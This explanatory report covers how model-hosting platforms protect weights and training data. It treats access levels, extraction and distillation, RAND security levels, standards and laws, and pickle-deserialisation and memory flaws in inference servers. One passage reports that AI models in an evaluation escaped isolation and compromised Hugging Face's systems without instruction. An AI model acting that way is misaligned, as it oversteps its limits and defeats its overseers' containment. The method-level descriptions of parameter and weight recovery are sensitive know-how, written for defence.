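# Protecting proprietary models and training data on platforms that serve outside users

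## What a hosting platform holds and what outside users can reach

A model-hosting platform is a set of machines and software that runs AI models and answers queries from people who do not own the models. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are commercial examples. Other platforms serve researchers from many institutions who share one model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties: the model's owner, the user who sends an input, and the provider who runs the machines. One organisation can fill two of these roles.

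A platform needs the whole model in unencrypted form to produce an answer. Cryptographers have ways of computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI models at the scale and speed a service needs. The decrypted model therefore stays in memory while the service runs, and technical protection depends on who can access that memory and how much the answers reveal.

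A hypothetical platform serves one proprietary model with 70 billion parameters to 500 outside researchers. The model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the same dimensions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its openly released models, gives for the 70-billion-parameter version. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

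### How the model turns text into an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives an average of four tokens for every three words. Each token has a number, so a prompt reaches the model as a list of numbers.

The weights are the numbers the model learned during training, 70 billion of them here, and they don't change afterward. The training data is the text it learned from, and the serving machines don't need a copy. But the weights retain some passages that the model can repeat word for word, so anyone who can query it has some access to the training data too.

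Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes for each input. In the example model, every token passes through the 80 layers as a vector of 8,192 numbers, and each layer changes the vector. Gradients measure how much a chosen result would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. Training uses them to adjust the weights, and researchers use them to trace which parts of a model produced an answer. The model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients.

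The final step matters a good deal for security. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write it in this form:

probabilities = softmax(W · h)

Here h is the last activation vector, with 8,192 entries, and W is a matrix of weights with one row for each of the 128,000 tokens. Multiplying them gives every token a raw score. Softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to 1. For a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log-probability is the raw score minus the same constant, 2.41. A user who sees log-probabilities, and not just the chosen token, therefore sees the output of the last weight matrix almost directly.

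### The path of one query

When a researcher at another university sends the model a question, it first reaches the platform's gateway, a server that checks her identity, applies her quota, records the request and passes it on. Neither her laptop nor the gateway holds any part of the model. The staff who run the gateway can read her questions and the replies, but they would need separate access to the machines behind the gateway to reach the weights.

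Those machines run an inference server, the software that operates the model. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes an open-source one that splits the work among several processes. An API server process turns the text into tokens, and an engine core process decides which requests run next. Each GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic, has its own worker process that loads weights and runs the computation. On a machine with four GPUs, each worker would hold a quarter of the example model, or 35 GB. The first two processes don't need the weights, but they commonly share a machine with the workers, so an intruder who takes over either one could reach the weight file much more easily than an outside user could. This is one reason to have a gateway. vLLM's security guidance warns that the server's API key protects only some of its endpoints, and that operators should never expose its internal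 ports to the public internet.

The workers read the weights at start-up from storage, where the file sits in one piece and can stay encrypted. In the GPU's working memory the numbers have to be readable. Several groups of people can therefore touch them:

- administrators of the inference machines
- anyone who can change the software those machines run
- anyone with both the stored file and its decryption key
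- the provider's own operators, who can often duplicate or reconfigure a machine through its management interface without ever logging in to it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have standing access to such systems. An engineer who needs to get in would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason.

The platform generates the reply one token at a time. The workers compute scores, the server picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The API server turns the tokens back into words, and the gateway forwards them to the user. The platform doesn't send her any weights in an ordinary request, but everything she receives depends on them, so it matters what the platform returns.

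### Text, log-probabilities, fine-tuning and internals

With the most limited access, users can only send text prompts and read text answers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders who assess the most advanced models often get no more than this, and they get it at the developer's discretion.

A platform can add log-probabilities to its output, usually for the few most likely tokens at each step. Researchers like them because they show directly how the model distributes probability across tokens, which otherwise takes many repeated queries to estimate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a user can analyse log-probabilities to work out details of the architecture, such as the model's width.

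With fine-tuning, the user supplies examples and the platform trains the model further on them. This changes the model's behaviour without showing the user its weights. Charnock and colleagues worry that the user could learn, for instance, which training examples remove a model's safeguards, knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked.

Access to internals lets a user read and alter activations and compute gradients. A platform can offer this access without handing over the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for letting outsiders run any process they like on a model without being able to copy its parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), to give academic researchers this kind of access to models whose weights are already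 public. The risk is higher for a secret model, because activations and gradients give an attacker far more data to work with.

Log-probabilities and activations are also much larger than text. In the example model, one token of text is a few bytes, while its log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, at 2 bytes each, take 256 KB, and its activations from all 80 layers take 1.3 MB. A researcher who saves every layer's activations for about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, transfers as many bytes off the platform as the weight file contains. A system that only counts bytes can therefore flag honest interpretability work as theft.

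Researchers usually label levels of access by colour, but they define the colours differently. Charnock and colleagues count viewing a model's raw reasoning as black-box access and fine-tuning the model on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes raw reasoning as grey-box and custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box", a category separate from the colour scale. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployment's logs, system prompts and tool records but not the model. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" is therefore vague unless it lists what the API will return.

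### Four losses

"Model extraction" is just as ambiguous. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) uses the term for copying a model's behaviour, calculating its parameters and extracting its training data, while RAND lists model extraction and distillation as separate attacks. It is clearer to describe each attack by what the attacker obtains.

| Loss | What the attacker works from | What the attacker ends up holding |
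|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A break-in, an insider or physical access | The 140 GB file, which is the model itself |
| Parameter recovery | Results from the API, typically log-probabilities | Some of the weights, too few to run |
| Distillation | A large collection of the model's answers | A different model that behaves similarly |
| Training-data extraction | Prompts that set off memorised text | Passages of the training data, and no model |

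Theft of a model's weights is the most complete loss, because the owner can no longer monitor use of the stolen copy, enforce limits on it or withdraw it. To run the copy, the thief still needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Training the same model from scratch would cost far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

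Parameter recovery has so far obtained only parts of models. Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. In the example model, the same matrix has 128,000 × 8,192 entries, about 1.05 billion numbers or 1.5% of the model's parameters, and the attacker would know them only up to an unknown linear transformation. This would reveal the model's width, but the matrix alone could not be used to answer questions.

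Distillation gives the attacker a working model that contains none of the owner's weights. The owner's loss is a matter of degree. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original in some domain, from fidelity, where it gives nearly the same output on every input. A competitor who wants a good coding assistant needs only accuracy. Either way, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the attacker can study the copy offline or retrain it for harmful purposes, and the platform's access controls no longer apply.

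Training-data extraction recovers text from the training set without taking the model itself. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes extraction, which reproduces the originals verbatim, from model inversion, which produces "fuzzy" representative examples. Extraction may harm people who have no connection to the model's owner, such as patients or authors whose words went into the training set.

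A platform also has secrets outside these four, such as its system prompts and the logs of 500 researchers' queries.

### When a user downloads a fine-tuned model

Suppose one of the 500 users fine-tunes the hosted model on her own data and asks for the resulting file. Her data produced the changes to the model, so she has some claim to the file. Whether the model's owner loses anything by giving it to her depends on what it contains.

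Many services fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. The adjusted matrix is W′ = W + BA. A square matrix of width 8,192 has 67 million entries. With a typical thin dimension of 16, B and A together have 262,144, or 0.4% as many.

If she downloads only B and A, which together are called an adapter, she holds corrections to matrices she has never seen, and none of the four losses has occurred. Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service that works this way. The downloaded archive contains the adapter and a configuration file, according to the company's *Downloading Weights*. A companion page, *Manage Checkpoints*, explains how to merge the adapter into a standalone model, but this requires a copy of the base model, which the user has to get elsewhere.

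If the platform does the merging and gives her W′, she has a 140 GB file that runs without the platform. The platform allowed the download, but in terms of what she holds, the owner is in the same position as if the weights had been stolen.

Releasing only merged weights W′ gives the original W little protection once several merged versions are in circulation. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) describes how to recover W from such versions, which all share the same W and differ from it only by a low-rank correction. The method averages the versions, estimates and subtracts each one's correction, then averages again and repeats. Five versions were enough for an image classifier, and recovering the original weights of Mistral-7B, a language model, took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs. On a platform with 500 users,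 a handful of them colluding is a realistic worry. The method requires released weight files, not API results, so the platform must already have given away a working model.

The remaining option is to keep the fine-tuned version on the server and let the user query it there. She then has only query access, though she could still distil the model or try to extract data from it. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning in this form, but it notified developers on 7 May 2026 that it is closing the service. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and finished models will run until OpenAI retires the base model. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announces extended training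 on those two models for current customers.

### What it takes to say that a defence works

"Known to work" can mean very different things, so the phrase should come with a rating of the evidence behind it. The best evidence is a record of what happened when real attackers attacked a live service that used the defence. Even this record contains only the attacks that somebody noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

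The middle grade is a test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes method to get round it. The lowest grade covers tests against a naive attacker, who runs a known attack unchanged, and measures supported only by expert judgement. The difference between the two attackers matters when a platform stops returning log-probabilities. Any script that reads them then fails, so the defence would pass a naive test. But Carlini and colleagues had already developed a version of their attack for APIs that withhold log-probabilities and still let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens.

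Much of the advice on guarding weights is based on expert judgement. RAND's five security levels, for example, draw mainly on interviews with 32 specialists. Those specialists disagreed about several kinds of attack, and most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific ones was highly uncertain. Such judgement is a reasonable basis for planning, but it is weak evidence that a particular measure stops attackers.

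## Attackers, security levels and published standards

Officials, AI companies and journalists mostly use a scale that RAND published in 2024 to describe how well a laboratory guards its model weights. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a system could probably withstand. RAND's team listed ways to steal weights, asked experts which attackers could carry out each one, and used the answers to work out what defences were needed.

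### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are common in ordinary computer crime, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, or a forgotten copy of a sensitive file on a poorly secured machine. Others involve buildings, suppliers or people, including an agent who trains for years to get a job at the target organization. Only five vectors are specific to AI, and two of those, model extraction and distillation, require only API access.

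Some attacks use cheap equipment or known flaws. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. The thieves who broke into the password manager LastPass began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

For each vector and each class of attacker, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protections. Where a class scored above 1, the defences against that vector went into the benchmark for the matching level. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals can leave them out. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and each covers only one operation, so an attacker who tries many times has better odds.

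| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, narrow interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
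| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing (memory shielded from the machine's operator), four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a platform with strong encryption and one unguarded backup is only as secure as that backup.

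RAND's framework covers the theft or imitation of weights but excludes training data, so a platform could meet every requirement for SL3 and still leak memorised text through its answers. The framework does include some measures against hostile queries. SL2 puts a secret prefix in front of each prompt, SL3 caps the number of queries per set of credentials, SL4 rewrites the model's outputs, and SL5 makes every response take the same time. The experts were unsure how well most of the AI-specific measures work.

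The five classes also describe only human attackers, which now looks incomplete. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, got past the controls isolating them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. A small team with agents like these could try attack vectors that the experts scored in 2024 as out of its reach.

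### How far the example platform could go

SL2 is a realistic target for the platform with 500 researchers. It requires thorough, routine work on passwords, updates, email security and an inventory of copies. A competent university computing centre could do most of this. The experts largely agreed on what belongs at SL1 and SL2, but SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

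Research platforms start to have difficulty at SL3. At that level, any code that touches the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside software as possible. But inference servers such as vLLM depend on a large body of open-source code, and researchers who study a model's internals want complex access. SL3 also requires continual penetration testing, an elite outside team to attack the system, and security staff with experience of state-backed hackers. A grant-funded consortium would struggle to hire these specialists. A platform that returned only text and had a handful of administrators might reach SL3 with the owner's money, but one that let researchers run their own code beside the model probably wouldn't.

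The obstacle at SL4 is the hardware limit on output. RAND had in mind models that take up terabytes, which are slow to smuggle out, but the example model takes up only 140 GB. If each of the 500 researchers saved every layer's activations for just 1,000 tokens a day, they would export about 655 GB a day in total, more than four times the size of the weight file. A limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights would therefore also block this research. A platform built to serve remote users cannot meet SL5.

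If a laboratory at SL3 lends its model to a platform at SL2, a thief will target the platform, so the model is effectively at SL2.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

The richest developers don't seem to have fully reached SL3 either. The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story and includes a statement by Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic disputed how the report characterised RAND's assessments and objected that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems.

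That is a reasonable objection, because an outsider can't see whether a control works. But according to Faisal, Anthropic itself wrote in its August risk report that its present defences don't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers with chains of new zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't know about), and that every other frontier developer falls short in the same way. SL3 is meant to stop a class of attackers that includes insiders, so this statement is hard to reconcile with a completed SL3.

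Thiergart (*Security*, May 2025) gave a personal estimate that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that works on the top level. If both accounts are right, the leaders have moved less than one level in eighteen months.

### A draft standard for SL5

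The task force has begun turning SL5 into requirements that an engineer could build to. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in the blanks for one kind of use and adds guidance. For example, control SC-7 requires an organisation to keep publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks, with a choice of physical or logical separation. The SL5 overlay marks the choice "not applicable" because an SL5 network has no publicly accessible components.

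In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, and up to $1 billion. To defend against this attacker, they put every system that touches the weights into a "weight enclave" inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclave. A physical cap on outgoing data is supposed to hold even when every alarm has failed. People enter the protected rooms in pairs, and links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

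Interpretability research counts as direct access to the weights, so it happens inside the enclave, where interactive coding is forbidden. A researcher couldn't open a notebook, look at some activations and try another idea, because she would have to submit code and wait for it to be tested and signed before running it. This would drastically change how such research is done.

The draft is intended for a laboratory whose AI does much of its research internally. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a model could still answer queries at SL5. Under the draft it can, but only for people inside the isolated network. The draft also treats the model's outputs as assets to protect, because an adversary could use them to distill the model.

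Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance network link can withstand this attacker. The draft belongs in the lowest grade of evidence because it records what experienced people think would work, and no one has yet attacked a facility built to its specifications.

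### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A cap on outgoing data helps protect weights because they are large, but it is less useful for a laboratory's algorithmic insights, the methods that make its models better, which can fit in a few lines of code or a spoken remark. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, adapts the 2024 framework to these insights. It identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same classes of attacker.

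The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, in which few people or machines hold a complete insight and each person learns only what the job needs. The first two levels extend ordinary company practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets and controls on insiders. At ISL4 and ISL5 a laboratory may need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

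Keeping insights secret hinders researchers more than a locked server room does, because they make progress by sharing what they find. Secrecy also affects the decision to host a model at all. The people who run the platform need to know the architecture, and anyone studying the internals will learn a good deal about it. An owner who considers the architecture secret has to decide whether to disclose it before handing over the model, since server settings can't remove what researchers have already learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting.

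### What an auditor can check today

RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an auditor who wants to issue a formal opinion needs another source. NIST's AI-specific work is the obvious candidate, but it isn't ready. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans five overlays, including one for AI developers, and lists model weights among the components to protect. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write that in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST had planned to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project listed a concept paper and an annotated outline, but no draft overlay.

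The outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI and assumes a moderate-impact system, the middle of the government's three grades. SL4, by comparison, calls for FedRAMP High, the government's strictest baseline for cloud services. Following the NIST overlay would be optional even once it was finished.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is broader and less specific. It organises advice under the outcomes of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, and covers both the security of AI systems and attacks and defences that use AI. NIST planned a full public draft for 2026. After working sessions in April and May, NIST still lists the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, as "Reviewing Comments".

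A hosting platform can get more immediate use from *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and their British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts. They wrote this advice, which has no certification scheme, for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. They recommend isolating the stored weights, hardening every interface to them, and returning only the data a task needs, to give users less material for reconstructing the model or its training data.

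ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in December 2025. The standard is voluntary and sets baseline security requirements for AI, with separate duties for developers, system operators and those who look after data. Anyone who offers an API to outside users must put controls on it, such as a rate limit to slow reverse engineering. The platform decides how strict that limit should be. Developers must also protect confidential weights and training data in proportion to the risk. Of the published documents that an auditor could apply as requirements, EN 304 223 comes closest to covering both theft and extraction.

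Customers are more likely to ask for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, neither of which is about AI. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies how an organisation manages information security. The organisation decides which operations to include, assesses the risks, picks controls and explains any it leaves out, and an outside body checks that it does this consistently. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on the controls a service company says it has. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Either ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 can cover the machines that hold the model weights, or leave them out if the organisation limits the scope to its office network. ISO/IEC 27090, a companion guide, does address attacks specific to AI, including model theft, but it was still a draft in 2025 and, as guidance, doesn't lead to a certificate.

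### Duties in law

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can use the July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, roughly the same list as SL3's. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, because stealing it would add little danger. Theft of an exempt model could still harm its owner commercially.

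California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its security duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of security. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so the requirement might not cover a model stolen by a competitor.

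New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's text but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the details of what the auditors must check are settled.

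These duties probably do not apply to the example platform. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is below the European threshold and far below the American ones. The laws also apply to developers, and the platform only hosts the model. OpenAI has proposed that governments require inference providers, the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. Until a government does so, the platform's duties to the owner come mostly from its contract.

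| Standard or duty | Whom it binds | Covers weights? | Covers extraction through queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI overlays | Nobody | Named in the plan | Not settled |
| NIST's Cyber AI profile | Nobody | As part of the AI system | Not settled |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Nobody | Yes | Partly, by trimming what the API returns |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Those who adopt it | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
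| ISO/IEC 27001 | Those who seek the certificate | If in scope | Not by name |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nobody | Yes | Yes, as guidance |
| SOC 2 | Those who commission a report | If in scope | Not by name |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Yes | Indirectly, through hardened interfaces |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Yes, with no minimum level | Not by name |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Much as in California | Not by name |
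| White House accord | Companies that signed | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards |

### Whether anyone can keep out a state

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. The experts disagreed about whether it ever would be. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

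In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, makes the optimistic case. Nevo concedes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such an operation, but attributes this to a lack of money, time and coordination. Under Nevo's plan, the government would start with small pilot facilities that run models without training them, have the National Security Agency and others attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, and then build full-scale data centres for tens of billions of dollars. RAND excluded from SL5 any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, which supports the view that reaching SL5 is an engineering job.

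Pessimists point out that American intelligence agencies have lost some of their own hacking tools, even though they care about secrecy more than any AI company does. Most long-running state intrusions last for years before anyone notices, so defenders are always designing against an out-of-date list of attacks. A recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can also pose as a campaigner for openness to an engineer who already thinks the laboratory is too secretive. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that there is no time to bring supply chains onshore, which leaves defenders relying on chips and equipment that somebody else could have altered. Finally, a model has to exist in readable form somewhere while it is in use.

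Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "secure". The pessimists are right that security can't be guaranteed. The optimists have one good argument for the weaker claim that most top-priority operations would fail for a few years, which is that a physical cap limits how much data can leave over the network, however the intruder got in. The cap does not limit what someone carries out of the door, which is why so much of the SL5 draft deals with rooms and people. I think this evidence shows at most that such security is plausible but unproved for an isolated facility. Nothing now available can secure a platform with outside users against state attackers, and an owner who needs that protection should not put the model there.

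Who should pay for security is a separate question. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a stolen model and loses ground to rivals if it spends heavily on security when they don't. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want the federal government to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility.

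### Whether a certificate shows security

The argument for certification is that someone checks a company's security practices. Many break-ins exploit a missed update or a stolen password, and an auditor who samples months of records will catch a company that has a policy on updates but doesn't install them. There is some evidence that certification helps. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic controls, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But careful organisations are probably more likely to seek the certificate, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

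An auditor checks whether a company follows its rules, but those rules may be the wrong ones. The American retailer Target passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. About two months later, thieves began taking some 40 million card numbers from its tills. RAND acknowledges that its own security levels carry the same risk, since a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs. The risk is greater for a model platform because the most common certificates don't mention weights or extraction. A platform could hold both ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a clean SOC 2 report while its API returned log-probabilities to any user who requested them.

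A certificate is decent evidence that a platform has basic protections, roughly those in SL1 and SL2, but very little evidence that it could stop a determined thief. An owner can make an audit more useful by specifying in the hosting agreement that it must cover the inference machines, the stored weights and the query API. The agreement can also require exfiltration tests. Control SC-7(10) in SP 800-53 already includes these, at a frequency each organisation chooses. A tester who spends two weeks trying to get the weight file out will give the owner a better idea of its safety than a review of the platform's policies.

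## Securing the serving software and separating its users

A tester trying to extract the model's weights would probably start with the inference server, because it holds the decrypted weights in memory and accepts input from other machines. Some flaws allow remote code execution, which means an outsider can run a program of their choice on the server. That program has the server's permissions, so it can read the weights without getting past any other defense.

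Many of the worst flaws of this kind in 2025 and 2026 were in the channels that parts of the serving software use to pass data to each other, and had little to do with the text that users type.

### One mistake in many projects

To send an object from one process to another, often on a different machine, an inference server turns it into a string of bytes (serialisation), and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes (deserialisation). Pickle, a format built into Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call functions on the receiving machine. Unpickling data from an untrusted sender therefore lets that sender run code on the machine.

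In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled data from a network port that required no login. The port used ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives and unpickles data in one step. Over the next year the researchers found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied the code from each other's projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it is adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers borrowed from both, according to The Hacker News (2025).

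The developers chose different fixes. Meta switched to JSON, a text format that carries data and no instructions, and Modular switched to MessagePack, a compact binary format. vLLM changed its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA added a check called HMAC, in which the sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but not an intruder who has stolen it from one of the workers. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none.

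The same mistake recurred in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220* (a CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue) describes it in LightLLM, another inference server. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) reported it in April in the scheduler of KTransformers versions up to 0.5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) reported it there again in July, in versions up to 0.6.3. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy checked whether a message was of the right type only after unpacking it, by which time the sender's code had already run.

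SGLang had at least three more cases. Orca Security described two, in optional modules for generating images and for splitting work between machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) covers a third, in a backup subsystem. Each affects only servers with that feature turned on, so a platform that serves only text can avoid them by leaving unused features off.

### LMCache and llama.cpp

LMCache stores a model's intermediate results so that servers such as vLLM don't have to recompute them. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in the mode where LMCache runs as a separate server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the cause is again an unauthenticated ZeroMQ port and a pickle that the server unpacks before checking the message type. By default the server accepts connections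 only from its own machine, but the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the port on every network interface, exposing it to other machines.

No fixed version existed on the day of disclosure, and for nine days operators who needed this mode had only their network settings to protect them. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed a fixed version, 0.5.6, on 16 October. The developers replaced pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted types, restricted the example configurations to the local machine, and stopped running the official containers as root, the account with full control of a machine.

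The llama.cpp flaw, CVE-2026-137567, has a different cause. llama.cpp is a widely used inference engine written in C and C++, languages in which the programmer must check that data stays within its allotted memory. Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) explains that an optional component for spreading a model over several machines skipped this check when a request involved an empty array, so a client could write to memory it should not access. The developers released the fix on 24 November, two days before the public disclosure, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) listed no known attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes an earlier flaw in the same component, which also skipped a bounds check when one field was zero.

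Removing pickle would not have protected llama.cpp. But both programs had an internal port that required no login, and an attacker needed to be able to reach that port to exploit either one. The llama.cpp project had warned users that the component was "fragile and insecure" and unfit for an open network.

Many operators ignore such warnings or never read them. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet, some clearly on production inference servers, though it didn't establish how many were vulnerable. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own computer.

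### Break-ins at hosting companies

On 8 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of a hosting company's live inference servers, then reached other internal systems, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. They could also have watched requests being processed on the server, including those in confidential mode, which ran inside a trusted execution environment. That hardware keeps out the machine's operator, but the vulnerable software was running inside it.

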